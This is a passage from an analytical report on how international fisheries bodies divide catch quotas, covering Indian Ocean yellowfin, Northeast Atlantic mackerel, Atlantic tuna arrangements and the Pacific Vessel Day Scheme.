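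This only weakly deters a single year of overfishing. A government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values a tonne lost in two years at about 0.91 tonnes today, so it gains slightly by overfishing. At the higher deduction rate, it loses the equivalent of 1.13 tonnes today for each extra tonne caught, so overfishing leaves it worse off.

Objecting carries separate penalties. Other members may not charter vessels to or from an objector, may not transfer quota to it, and should avoid exporting fishing vessels to it "to the extent possible". South Africa's draft would have banned such exports. These measures resemble the penalty for leaving an agreement in the game-theory models of cooperation, but they affect objectors unevenly. India probably loses little because its yellowfin fleet consists mostly of small local boats, while a country that hopes to build a fleet by hiring or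 importing foreign vessels could lose a lot.

The commission also protects members from being bound when too many others opt out. If the objectors' quotas reach 15 per cent of the TAC (65,530 tonnes), Resolution 26/01 does not take effect. The idea came from the 2025 skipjack rule, Resolution 25/03. Under that rule, if the objectors' catches came to 10 per cent of the TAC, the limits were to apply only in 2026 and the commission would have to reconsider them.

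India, Korea and Somalia objected to the skipjack limits. IOTC's *Rapport sur les MCG actuelles* (2026) explains that this didn't trigger the clause because India and Korea together had limits of 35,000 tonnes, less than 6 per cent of the total, and Somalia had none. So the secretariat counted the objectors' limits, not what they might catch. IOTC's *Limites de captures allouees SKJ* (2026) confirms that the rule has applied to everyone else since 21 October 2025, with a TAC of 628,606 tonnes.

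The yellowfin clause gives members with large quotas much more power than those with small ones. The European Union has 16.7 per cent of the TAC, so it is the only party that could stop the resolution by objecting alone. Somalia's objection counts for 1.1 per cent. The cuts to India's and Oman's quotas made the clause harder to trigger, whether or not anyone intended that. Objections by India, Oman and Somalia would come to 12.6 per cent of the final TAC with the adopted quotas, down from 16 per cent with those in South Africa's draft.

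### India and Somalia object

India filed its objection on 16 July 2026, in a letter published in IOTC's *Objection de l'Inde aux résolutions CTOI 26/01 et 26/02* (2026). It wrote that its quota of 25,000 tonnes was more than 6,000 tonnes below its reported catch for 2024, while most other major fishing members had received quotas above their own catches, and that it saw no objective reason for this difference. It also repeated the case it had made in the allocation committee for its small coastal boats.

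The catch and quota figures support India's main complaint. If most of the large fleets can catch more than they did in 2024, the 53,000-tonne reduction has to come from a few others. The five countries that stayed outside the 2021 plan received quotas totalling 102,000 tonnes, while they and any overfishing members appear to have caught about 158,000. The cuts therefore fall mostly on former objectors.

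But one reason to treat these countries differently is that they caught their fish in 2024 without the limits that the 2021 plan imposed on others. If the commission had based their quotas on that year, it would have rewarded them for objecting, and members that had limited their catch could reasonably have refused to do so again. India wants more weight for coastal states' rights and needs, yet it measures its loss against its own recent catch. In the same letter, it lists historical catches among the things an allocation should recognise.

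Somalia's objection followed at the end of July, and IOTC (2026) published its reasons. Somalia argues that its EEZ is the richest in the Indian Ocean for yellowfin, that 5,000 tonnes is unrelated to what those waters can yield, and that its artisanal fishers already catch more. In its view, the quotas reflect the members' bargaining power rather than science.

Somalia is right that science did not produce the table, but no scientific method could have produced it alone. Its claim about its own waters is harder to assess, because scientists can't yet measure the fish in each EEZ. Somalia also objected to the rules on statistics, because deadlines for correcting old catch data might harm a country that is only now improving its records. It is reconstructing its catches for 2017 to 2025 and adding to the six landing sites where it collects data.

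Somalia's objection to the penalties is the strongest of all. The treaty gives every member the right to object, and Somalia considers it wrong to punish a developing coastal state for using that right by restricting its access to charters and vessels. The restrictions would harm Somalia more than India because Somalia still has to build a modern fleet. But if members can object without penalty, each can easily leave the catch cuts to others.

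Japan addressed this problem in a letter of 24 August, which IOTC (2026) circulated. It accepted that members have a right to object but asked them to consider the effort that went into the agreement before doing so. It wrote that members had made concessions to reach a balanced result and that objections would discourage compromise in future talks. This argument is strongest against a member that wins concessions and then objects. Neither India nor Somalia fits that description, at least for yellowfin, because India's quota went down during the negotiations and Somalia's stayed the same.

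Both poorer coastal states and richer members have used objections. Korea objected to the skipjack limits, and Moosa writes that objections by the European Union have hindered efforts to control drifting devices that attract tuna.

India's letter moved the resolution's effective date to 18 November 2026, according to the secretariat's circular, IOTC (2026). Other members may object until then, though none is known to have done so since Somalia. India and Somalia together have 30,000 tonnes, or 6.9 per cent of the TAC. A further objection by any one of Iran, Seychelles, Indonesia, the Maldives or the European Union would void the resolution. An objection by Sri Lanka alone would leave the objectors' combined share about 2,300 tonnes below the amount needed.

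If nobody else objects, the rules are as follows:

| Members | Until the new limits apply | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Most members | 2021 plan | Resolution 26/01 |
| Iran, Madagascar and Oman | Older plans | Resolution 26/01 |
| India and Somalia | Older plans | Older plans |

This would leave far fewer fish outside the main rule than before. If India's catch stays at its 2024 level, it will exceed its rejected quota by a little over 6,000 tonnes, or about 1.4 per cent of the TAC. Somalia's catch is less certain. The bigger risk is that either country expands its fishing, as both say they want to.

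### Science, data and industry pressure

The slow progress and the high total may reflect a dispute over the science as well as the quarrel over shares. To estimate the size of the stock, scientists rely heavily on catch per unit effort (CPUE), which is how much fish longliners catch for a given amount of fishing. A falling CPUE usually suggests that there are fewer fish. In 2024 the scientists made an error in processing these data, and in 2025 they ran the model again with corrected figures.

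The error may explain why members waited until 2026 to set a new total, since few governments would want to accept limits based on a faulty assessment. But it does not explain why the total is so high, because the corrected run gave much the same MSY as the original, and the scientists' advice to keep catches below it never changed.

Poor data better explain some of the excess catch. Several members have trouble reporting their artisanal fleets' catch by species, and some have not met the requirement for observers to cover at least 5 per cent of fishing. There is also evidence that vessels from outside the commission may catch substantial amounts of yellowfin, which the quotas do not cover.

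Still, uncertain data and the dispute over shares are hard to separate, because a country's catch reports are used both to assess the stock and to support its claim to quota. South Africa's draft gave Oman 35,763 tonnes, its average reported catch from 2010 to 2024, because nobody had verified Oman's higher recent figures. If the secretariat could verify them, the commission was to reconsider Oman's limit.

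Industry pressure is the hardest of these causes to measure. The European fleet's association attended the meeting in Malé and welcomed what the outcome meant for its quota. But in 2024 industry groups joined environmental organisations in urging the commission to reduce overfishing of yellowfin, as Saving Seafood reported. Companies that sell tuna may care mostly about a healthy stock, while those that own ships also need a quota. The pressure to keep the total high probably comes mainly from the shipowners, through governments defending their national shares.

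For skipjack, unlike yellowfin, members have adopted a management procedure, a formula agreed in advance that turns data about the stock into a recommended TAC. Members can still dispute shares and object to them, as India, Korea and Somalia did, but it is harder to raise the total quietly to make room for one more claim. The commission wants to consider a procedure for yellowfin in 2028.

### A recovery without agreed shares

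In 2024, scientists assessed yellowfin as neither overfished nor subject to overfishing, even though the members had no permanent shares and five of them were outside the main plan. Tanzania, Kenya and Mauritius credit the recovery to ten years of catch limits. If they are right, temporary and incomplete limits can help a stock recover while members are still arguing over shares.

The assessment is open to doubt, however. Apart from the CPUE error, it depends on assumptions about recruitment, the number of young fish that join the stock each year. A few years of high recruitment can make a stock grow even if the fleets don't limit their catch, and the growth may end when those years do. The new run in 2025 was a check on the earlier result, not a full assessment. Tanzania, Kenya and Mauritius consider the uncertainties resolved, but members still acknowledged them in the text they adopted.

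The forecasts also leave less room for larger catches than the word "recovery" suggests. At the 2023 catch of about 401,000 tonnes, the stock would have an 83 per cent chance of still being large enough to produce the MSY in 2033. At catches within the MSY range, the forecast gives the chance only as above 50 per cent. The commission adopted the TAC of 436,867 tonnes without knowing the risk at that catch. It has asked its scientists to calculate it, and the result is due in 2027.

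A full assessment is due the same year, and the commission will review the resolution in 2028. If the MSY turned out to be 400,000 tonnes and the commission lowered the TAC to match, every quota would shrink by 8.4 per cent. India and Somalia would not have to make that cut unless they had withdrawn their objections, and any other member could object to the new total.

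## Northeast Atlantic mackerel: a dispute over shares among rich states

The Indian Ocean talks involve poverty and colonial history, either of which could explain why they have gone so badly. The dispute over Northeast Atlantic mackerel helps separate those causes from the difficulty of dividing fish at all. The states with this fish in their waters are the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, and the Faroe Islands and Greenland, which are self-governing parts of the Danish kingdom outside the EU. All are rich and have long catch records and well-funded scientists. Russia also fishes the stock, mostly on the high seas.

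These states have never all agreed on how to divide the catch. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises their governments each year, and catches have exceeded its advice by an average of 39 per cent since 2010, according to its *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025).

### Mackerel reach Iceland

Mackerel spawn in spring west of Europe, from Portugal to Scotland, and swim north in summer to feed. Few went as far as Iceland until about 2007, when large numbers began to spend the summer there. Warmer water, a growing stock and the search for food probably all contributed.

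Iceland's boats caught 4,222 tonnes of mackerel in 2006, 36,706 in 2007 and 112,286 in 2008. The Faroe Islands, which had fished mackerel on a small scale for years, increased their catch from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014.

Iceland was an unusual new entrant because the mackerel had moved into its exclusive economic zone. It had sovereign rights over the fish there, so the older parties couldn't require it to stay out of the fishery.

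The older parties, the EU (then including the UK) and Norway, called the new catches irresponsible but did not cut their own catch to make room for them. Their combined catch rose from 473,000 tonnes in 2007 to 577,000 in 2011, while that of Iceland and the Faroes rose from 50,000 to 281,000. Over the same years, ICES raised its advised maximum catch from 509,000 tonnes to 672,000. If the EU and Norway had stayed at their 2007 catch, the 2011 maximum would have left 199,000 tonnes for everyone else, which was less than the others wanted but a lot to bargain with.

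### Two ways to measure a claim

The older parties based their claims to a share mainly on catch history, while Iceland, which had almost none, based its claim on where the fish lived. Negotiators use the term "zonal attachment" for the share of a stock that lives in a country's EEZ. One way to calculate it is to add up the weight of fish in the zone in each month of the year and divide by the same sum for the whole stock.

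Countries can argue over zonal attachment as much as over the choice of reference years, because a country's share depends on what is counted. Suppose a country's zone holds 30 per cent of a stock during three summer months and none for the rest of the year. Its share is 7.5 per cent averaged over twelve months, but 30 per cent if the stock is surveyed only in summer. If the fish put on 60 per cent of their yearly growth in those three months, the country could also claim 18 per cent, its share of the growth.

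The two principles can give the same country very different quotas, as they did for Norway. Its share under a 2014 agreement was 22.5 per cent, close to its share of past catches. For 2021 its government set a quota of 298,299 tonnes, 35 per cent of the advised total, and justified it by the amount of mackerel in Norwegian waters. At the old percentage, the quota would have been about 192,000 tonnes.

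Catch locations are a poor substitute for surveys of the fish. ICES's figures show that the share of the catch taken in the waters from Greenland and Iceland to the Norwegian Sea rose from 20 per cent in 1998 to 49 per cent in 2014, which fits the fish moving north and west. But the share also jumped from 35 per cent in 2020 to 61 per cent in 2021, largely because Norwegian boats had lost access to British waters after Brexit and fished elsewhere.

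The table gives each party's share of the total catch in three periods, calculated from ICES's figures, next to the shares it later negotiated.

| Party | Catch 1998–2007 | Catch 2008–2013 | Catch 2014–2024 | 2014 agreement | 2025 deal, before transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.6% | 16.0% | 13.7% | none | 12.50% |
| Faroe Islands | 2.3% | 9.3% | 9.7% | 12.6% | 13.35% |
| Norway | 24.1% | 20.3% | 21.4% | 22.5% | 28.24% |
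| United Kingdom | 29.0% | 19.2% | 20.0% | part of the EU's | 25.36% |

Iceland's claim depends almost entirely on whether the years before 2008 count. Its agreed share in 2025 was slightly below its recent catch share, so either principle could explain it. Norway's agreed share, 28.24 per cent, is easier to interpret. It is well above any of Norway's catch shares and about halfway between the 22.5 per cent of 2014 and the 35 per cent Norway later claimed.

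Wealth doesn't predict which principle a government prefers. In these disputes, governments favour the rule that gives them more fish. The EU defends catch history both in the Indian Ocean, where most of its opponents are developing countries, and here, against countries as rich as itself. Norway and Iceland argue from location, much as Somalia does.

### A three-party deal and its end

In March 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands signed a five-year agreement. It gave the EU 49.3 per cent of the TAC, Norway 22.5 and the Faroes 12.6. The remaining 15.6 per cent was a reserve for Iceland, Greenland and Russia, which had not signed.

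A reserve of this kind keeps the total catch within the limit only if the outsiders accept it. The three signatories had divided 84.4 per cent of the limit among themselves, which left 15.6 per cent for Iceland, Greenland and Russia. But these outsiders took 26 per cent of the catch in 2014 and 34 per cent in 2018, which pushed the total above the limit.

The parties extended the agreement to the end of 2020, when the UK also left the EU's fisheries policy. They then had to treat the UK as a coastal state in its own right, and they did not agree on new shares. Norway and the Faroe Islands had both accepted limits under the old agreement. After it ended, Norway's catch rose from 212,000 tonnes in 2020 to 294,000 in 2022, and the Faroese catch rose from 69,000 tonnes in 2020 to 176,000 in 2023.

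### Agreed totals and separate quotas

The North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group, which represents 58 companies that buy or sell these fish, says talks went wrong even when the science was not in dispute. Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди* reports its complaint that states agree on a total catch and then set their own quotas, which together exceed it. In 2023 those quotas, including quota carried over from 2022, added up to 152 per cent of the catch ICES had advised.

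The table shows several years, in tonnes. Where ICES gave a range, the last column compares the catch with the upper end.

| Year | ICES advice | Sum of national quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 527,000–572,000 | 885,000 | 877,420 | 53% |
| 2014 | 927,000–1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,401,766 | 39% |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770,358 | 864,000 | 838,441 | 9% |
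| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,199,103 | 1,082,656 | 27% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (forecast) | 31% |

Catches mostly stayed close to or below the sum of the quotas. Governments had therefore authorised most of the overfishing since 2010, and better policing of boats would not have stopped it.

The dispute over shares can't explain all of the excess, though. From 2000 to 2007, before the quarrel with Iceland, catches exceeded the upper end of ICES's advice by an average of 15 per cent. That period is the better baseline, and the excess has more than doubled since then.

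Two Norwegian scientists, Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug, told FiskerForum that the mackerel stock declined from 2013 to 2022 mainly because of weak recruitment (too few young fish), although the fleets had also taken more than ICES recommended. A stock with few young fish needs lower catches, but the parties had not agreed how to share the cuts.

The mackerel dispute has only seven parties, all of them rich and with far better data than exist for the Indian Ocean, yet they failed in a similar way. A deadlock over shares therefore doesn't require poverty. Poverty may still make a deadlock worse, since poor states may have to consider whether a smaller quota would leave coastal villages without food, and none of the mackerel parties does. But Iceland and the Faroes depend on fish exports far more than the EU or the UK does, which may be part of the reason they have held out so long.

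### The four-party deal of December 2025

In September 2025 ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, a cut of 70 per cent. It estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below its limit of 3.07 million, under which a stock may no longer produce enough young.

When a stock is too small, ICES normally reduces fishing in proportion, which would have allowed a catch of 299,010 tonnes. But because the mackerel stock was below the danger line, ICES advised the lower catch, which would give the stock a 50% chance of being back above the line in 2027.

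On 15 December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes chose a total catch of 299,010 tonnes, one of the scenarios ICES had listed. ICES estimated that this raised the risk of the stock still being below the line in 2027 from 50 to 57 per cent. Even with no fishing, the risk was 39 per cent. The 57 per cent estimate applies only if all countries together catch 299,010 tonnes, and the four had no agreement with the EU, Greenland or Russia.

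The deal grew out of one that Norway, the UK and the Faroes had made in 2024. According to FiskerForum, the three adjusted some shares to bring Iceland in. The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives two sets of percentages:

| Party | Coastal state share | Net share after transfers | Quota for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,348 t |
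| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,939 t |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,881 t |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,396 t |
| Total | 79.45% | 79.45% | 237,563 t |

The UK gained 5.19 percentage points, about 15,500 tonnes, and the other three together gave up the same amount. The transfers came with agreements on access to fishing grounds, and Norway kept the right to catch a substantial part of its mackerel in British waters. The others seem to have traded quota for access. A side agreement with Norway, which the Scottish Government published, holds only while neither country changes its coastal state share.

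The four parties call the arrangement interim, but it runs through 2028 and continues after that unless one of them gives a year's notice or they agree on something else. They also want a report on where the mackerel live to be updated every year, and describe such research as a basis for quota shares. The updates could help them agree on the facts, but could also give a party a reason to reopen negotiations over the shares whenever the fish move.

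The Norwegian government presented the total as a 48 per cent reduction from 2025, and its fisheries minister said the goal was still an agreement with the EU and Greenland, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. In a response that EU Reporter carried, the EU said that the four had not consulted it and that the deal harmed its fishing industry. It also pointed out that their total was 72 per cent above the scientific advice. The EU's regulation used a preliminary limit of 156,921 tonnes for the first half of 2026, which is 90 per cent of what ICES had advised.

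European shipowners also objected to the shares. In Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*, they complained that giving four parties 79.45 per cent left too little for an EU claim based on "historical, sustainable track records". The word "sustainable" matters because it would exclude catches that others made under inflated quotas.

The figures support the complaint about space. From 2014 to 2024, the four parties took 65 per cent of the catch, while the EU's present members, Greenland and Russia took 35 per cent. The deal leaves those three 20.55 per cent, or about 61,400 tonnes in 2026. The EU's claim can be roughly estimated by taking its 49.3 per cent share in 2014 and subtracting the 27.83 per cent that its treaty with the UK now gives the UK, which leaves 21.5 per cent. Adding the four parties' shares brings the total to 101 per cent,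 with no share for Greenland or Russia included.

The EU chaired another round of talks between the six coastal states on 5 and 6 March 2026, but they made no progress. The European Commission said in The Brussels Times' *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy* that only the EU had set its "legitimate share" in a stable way. This describes the EU's behaviour fairly, but keeping a share stable does not account for the movement of the stock.

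### Closing ports and markets

The EU buys a lot of the other parties' fish, so it can punish them in ways that most fishing states can't. It did so in August 2013, after the Faroes had more than tripled their share of another stock, Atlanto-Scandian herring. The EU banned imports of Faroese herring and mackerel from the two stocks and closed its ports to the boats that fished them. It threatened Iceland with similar measures over mackerel but never imposed them.

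The Faroes signed the mackerel agreement in March 2014, while the EU's ban was in force, and the EU lifted the ban that August. The ban may have helped persuade them, but they also got 12.6 per cent of the mackerel, more than five times their share of the catch before 2008. The episode is therefore weak evidence that sanctions make a country accept a small quota.

After the deal of December 2025, European shipowners again asked for trade measures against those who overfished. The measures that followed in 2026 targeted Russia, which had set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes. The European Commission put this at 22.5 per cent of the total, almost five times Russia's share in 2004. In June the members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates the high seas there, limited Russia's catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. According to PerishableNews' *The European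 Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), the members also barred their vessels from refuelling Russian ships that exceeded the limit or taking fish from them at sea.

Russia objected, but the measures came into force on 28 August. An objection can exempt Russia from a catch limit, but others can still refuse to sell it fuel. The EU, the UK and Iceland also applied the limit in their own waters and ports. The EU had started doing so on 3 July and turned vessels away over the summer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

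The limit of 1,495 tonnes is 0.5 per cent of the total for 2026. Russia took 11 per cent of the catch from 2014 to 2024, so its quota was twice the share that its recent catch would support, and the limit is a small fraction of that share. The comparison with 2004 is less striking than it sounds, because Russia's actual catch that year was already 7.5 per cent of the total. The EU bases its own claim on its past catch but gave Russia's past catch hardly any weight. It had wider reasons to act, since it was already restricting Russian fish imports under its sanctions, so the case is a poor guide to how the mackerel states would treat a friendlier country that overfished.

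### The talks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the four parties and Greenland expected more bad news about the stock. They asked ICES to test rules that would still permit limited fishing if the stock was below safe limits (ICES, *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules (HCRs)*, 2026). The EU did not join the request.

At the end of September ICES put the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes and advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, twice its advice for 2026. A modest change in the estimate doubled the advice because the stock was back above the danger line, so the stricter rule no longer applied. The new advice was still 11 per cent below the roughly 400,000 tonnes that fleets were expected to catch in 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026).

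*Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that Ian Gatt, who chairs a group of Scottish catchers and processors, said the improvement "vindicates" the total that the coastal states had set for 2026. His conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. A year earlier, ICES had forecast a spawning stock of only 2.78 million tonnes in 2026 even with no fishing that year. The new estimate is higher, so restraint in 2026 can't account for the rise. It must come mostly from new data or from more young fish than ICES had assumed.

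The larger recommended catch made it easier to agree on a total. After talks in London from 20 to 22 October, the six coastal states accepted 352,900 tonnes for 2027, in line with ICES advice, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. They did not agree on shares and promised to resume those talks as soon as they could. The record of the meeting also lists recent quota transfers, including 8,080 tonnes of mackerel from the Faroe Islands to Russia, more than five times what NEAFC had allowed Russia to catch on the high seas.

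NEAFC then adopted the same total at its annual session by majority vote, with Russia voting against. Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год* reports that NEAFC set aside 1,765 tonnes for Russia, again 0.5 per cent, with penalties for exceeding it.

If the four parties keep their shares in 2027, they will take about 280,400 tonnes. The EU would take another 75,800 tonnes with a 21.5 per cent share, and Russia would take 79,400 if it claimed 22.5 per cent again and found ports and fuel elsewhere. Together, these catches would exceed the total they have all been advised to respect by 23 per cent, not including Greenland's catch.

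## Arrangements that have broken the deadlock

Some governments have broken a deadlock over quota shares without settling whose claim was right. They have agreed to temporary quotas, promised smaller fleets future growth, reserved part of the catch for newcomers, or let members lend and sell quota. A group of Pacific island states began selling foreign fleets the right to fish by the day, which has earned them far more than their old licences did.

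### Interim shares

Atlantic bigeye tuna combines several of these devices. ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, had lowered its TAC for bigeye in steps from 85,000 tonnes to 62,000. In 2024, after what ICCAT described in a press release as five years of extensive discussions, members agreed on a higher total and a new table of quotas. In Recommendation 24-01, ICCAT (2024) sorted the members into three groups for 2025 to 2027:

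| Group | Members and quotas in tonnes | Group total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Japan 13,866; European Union 13,576; Taiwan 9,151; China 4,624; Korea 1,100 | 42,317 | 58.0% |
| B | Brazil 6,825; Ghana 4,446; Curaçao 2,810; Senegal 2,546; Panama 2,430; El Salvador 1,980; Belize 1,956; Morocco 1,600 | 24,594 | 33.7% |
| C | All "small harvesters" together | 6,100 | 8.4% |
| Total | | 73,011 | 100% |

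These quotas add up to the TAC, as they did for Indian Ocean yellowfin, but here the members also tied the total to a new scientific assessment. They could keep 73,011 tonnes after 2025 only if the assessment showed at least a 65 per cent chance that the stock would be healthy in 2034. If the chance was lower, they had to reduce the total. They could consider raising it only if the chance was above 70 per cent.

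The members also agreed that the quotas were interim, gave nobody long-term rights and were "without prejudice to any future process of allocation". A government can sign these terms without conceding the principle behind its quota. Ghana, for example, can accept 4,446 tonnes for three years and still argue that it deserves twice as much. The terms also protect developing coastal states that catch little or no bigeye now but may want to later.

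The value of this protection depends on how the shares change afterwards, and they usually change slowly. Chile's share of South Pacific jack mackerel was 69 per cent in the "one-year" division of 2013 and is 66 per cent in the division that runs to 2033. Limits on Pacific bluefin tuna have a similar history. A draft by the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) again described the limits for 2027 and 2028 as without prejudice to a future agreement, and listed them next to average catches from 2002 to 2004.

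Korea challenged the bluefin shares in November 2026, while Japan wanted to keep them. Fishnews reported that a committee of the commission reached a compromise on 20 November, which the full commission still had to approve. For fish of 30 kilograms or more, quotas would rise by 25 per cent for Japan, from 8,421 to 10,526 tonnes, and for Taiwan, from 2,947 to 3,684. Korea's would rise from 501 to 880 tonnes. The same 25 per cent increase would give Korea 626 tonnes, and the other 254 would come from quota left unused in 2025. Korea's share of the three quotas would grow from 4.2 to 5.8 per cent, but the members kept the old proportions for the main increase.

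A state with a small interim share should therefore expect to keep roughly that share for a long time. The wording preserves the state's legal argument and may help get a first deal signed, but it gives the larger fleets no reason to give up part of their shares later.

### Growth set aside for smaller fleets

A government finds it easier to give up part of an increase than part of its present quota, and ICCAT used this in the bigeye deal. If the TAC rose in 2026, at least 20 per cent of the increase was to go to the small harvesters in group C, who started with 8.4 per cent of the total. If the TAC fell, group C would keep its 6,100 tonnes and the others would absorb the whole cut.

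Suppose a group has a share *s* of a total *T*, and receives a fraction *g* of any increase *D*. Its new share is

(*sT* + *gD*) / (*T* + *D*)

If the TAC rose from 73,011 to 85,000 tonnes and *g* were 20 per cent, group C would go from 6,100 to about 8,500 tonnes, or 10 per cent of the total. Its tonnage would grow by 39 per cent, but its share would rise by less than two percentage points. To reach 15 per cent under the same rule, group C would need a TAC of about 170,000 tonnes. Setting aside growth therefore redistributes a fishery slowly, and only while the stock is growing.

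The increase came a year later than the rule had envisaged. In November 2026 ICCAT raised the bigeye TAC to 85,000 tonnes for 2027, according to Orain's *El Gobierno Vasco valora positivamente el aumento de de cuotas de Bonito* (2026). The total rose by 16 per cent, but the European Union's quota rose by 13 per cent, according to Europa Press' *España mejora opciones de Pesca en el Atlántico con alzas de capturas*. The EU therefore gets roughly 15,400 tonnes, about 400 fewer than if it had kept its share. If the small harvesters had received 20 per cent of the increase and everyone else had divided the rest in proportion, the EU's quota would have grown by 14 per cent, so the result is close to what the 2024 rule would have produced. Belize also secured a larger quota, according to Mattu's *More Tuna for Belize Under New Atlantic Agreement* (2026).

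At the same meeting, ICCAT raised the TAC for northern albacore from 47,251 to 50,000 tonnes. The EU's quota rose by the same 5.8 per cent, from 35,816 to 37,900 tonnes, so its share did not change. A growing stock makes it easier for members to redistribute quota shares, but they still have to choose to do it.

The fleets that accepted cuts from 85,000 to 62,000 tonnes while the stock was small lose out, because they receive only part of the recovery now that the old total is back. This is a mild version of the problem that newcomers pose, and members may tolerate it because each still gets more fish than the year before.

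### Reserves for newcomers

Members can also leave part of the total unassigned so that a new country's share doesn't have to come from existing members, but this reserve must be large enough. In 2014 the mackerel states left 15.6 per cent for three outsiders that were already catching more than that, and the total catch exceeded the limit from the first year.

ICCAT's 6,100 tonnes for small harvesters work as a more flexible reserve. The countries in group C have no individual quotas, but if one of them catches more than 1,575 tonnes of bigeye in two consecutive years, a panel of members sets a binding limit for it. The 6,100 tonnes are not a limit either, but if the group catches more than that in any year, the panel has to reconsider the arrangement. Four countries that each caught 1,550 tonnes would together exceed the reserve, even though none of them had passed 1,575 tonnes.

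A small coastal state can therefore start a fishery without first persuading dozens of governments to give it a quota. To give the others some warning, a country in group C must declare by 31 January any plan to expand its fleet, and must submit a fishing plan if its catch exceeds 500 tonnes. However, the total catch depends partly on how fast these countries expand their fishing, and a country that hopes for its own quota has a reason to fish above the threshold for two years.

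For Atlantic bluefin, members admitted newcomers when the total catch limit rose. In November 2025 they raised the TAC by nearly 20 per cent to 48,403 tonnes, the most their scientists would recommend, and let in Mauritania, Namibia and Panama, among others. The industry association Europêche called the agreement "bittersweet" and complained that it had taken up almost the whole meeting, so members made no progress on sharing out yellowfin.

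### Lending and selling quota

National quotas go out of date as fleets change, and transfers let members adjust without renegotiating the whole table. Under the bigeye deal, Japan transfers 350 tonnes a year to China, and Korea may transfer up to 223 tonnes to Taiwan. These amounts are small, but China gets 7.6 per cent more than its quota without any member having to admit that the quota was too low.

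ICCAT barred the small harvesters from such transfers, while the Indian Ocean committee's draft would let a developing state without boats transfer its special quota. If a poor state can sell its quota, it earns money at once, but larger fleets will probably catch all the fish in the reserve. If it can't, some of the fish may stay in the sea, which helps the stock but earns the state nothing.

Serdy, the lawyer who criticised commissions for shutting out newcomers, would extend this trade by letting newcomers to a fully allocated fishery buy quota from the countries that hold it. Suppose A and B each hold 60 tonnes of a recovered stock and earn $200 a tonne, while C has better boats and could earn $300. If A and B each sell C 20 tonnes a year at $250 a tonne, each receives $5,000 for fish that would have earned it $4,000. C makes $2,000 after paying them. The total catch stays at 120 tonnes,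 and the members that rebuilt the stock are paid for the quota they give up.

But C could earn $12,000 by catching the same 40 tonnes on the high seas without buying quota. It will buy quota only if the members can keep its boats out or make fishing without quota expensive. Trade may also be unfair, because a poor coastal state might have to pay the countries that overfished the tuna for fish that swim through its own waters. Trade moves quota to whoever can earn the most from it, but the initial division determines who receives the money.

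### The Vessel Day Scheme

In the western Pacific, the coastal states sell fishing access. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Tokelau, a territory of New Zealand, also takes part. Their EEZs include some of the world's richest grounds for skipjack, the small tuna in most cans. Purse seiners from Japan, Korea, Taiwan, China and the United States do much of the fishing.

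Each government used to sell licences on its own, and a fleet that disliked one country's price could try its neighbour. In the 1990s the parties agreed to cap the number of boats, but owners could still build bigger ones. In December 2007 the parties began to limit fishing days instead.

The parties set a yearly limit on the total days fished in all their EEZs. In the commission's rules, this limit has long been about 44,000 days, close to what the fleets fished in 2010. The parties then divide the days among themselves. The original formula gave equal weight to each EEZ's share of the days fished by boats of any flag over seven years and its share of the tuna over ten years. A party with 20 per cent of the past fishing and 30 per cent of the tuna would get 25 per cent of the limit, or 11,000 days. A party can sell its days to foreign fleets, reserve some for local companies, or transfer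 them to another party.

This formula counts past catch but credits it to the country whose waters the boats fished in, rather than the country whose flag they flew. The Indian Ocean committee is still arguing over whether to phase in such a rule. The Pacific islands could use it from the start because the distant-water states had no vote.

Transfers of fishing days between the parties matter because the tuna move. In El Niño years, warm water spreads east and the skipjack follow it towards Kiribati. Parties further west then have days that few boats want, and can transfer them to a party that has run out.

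The parties also set a minimum price, which was $5,000 a day in 2012 and $8,000 in 2015, and many days have sold for more. By their own widely quoted figures, their income from the fishery rose from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million a year by the end of the decade. Spread over 44,000 days, that is an increase from about $1,360 to $11,360 a day. (The true prices vary, since local fleets often pay less.)

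Some of that increase came from higher tuna prices, which peaked around 2013. But tuna prices had fallen a long way by 2015, when the parties raised their minimum price for a fishing day to its new level, so the sellers' stronger position seems to explain much of the increase. In early 2016 the American fleet went without licences for several weeks because its owners had not paid for days they had agreed to buy.

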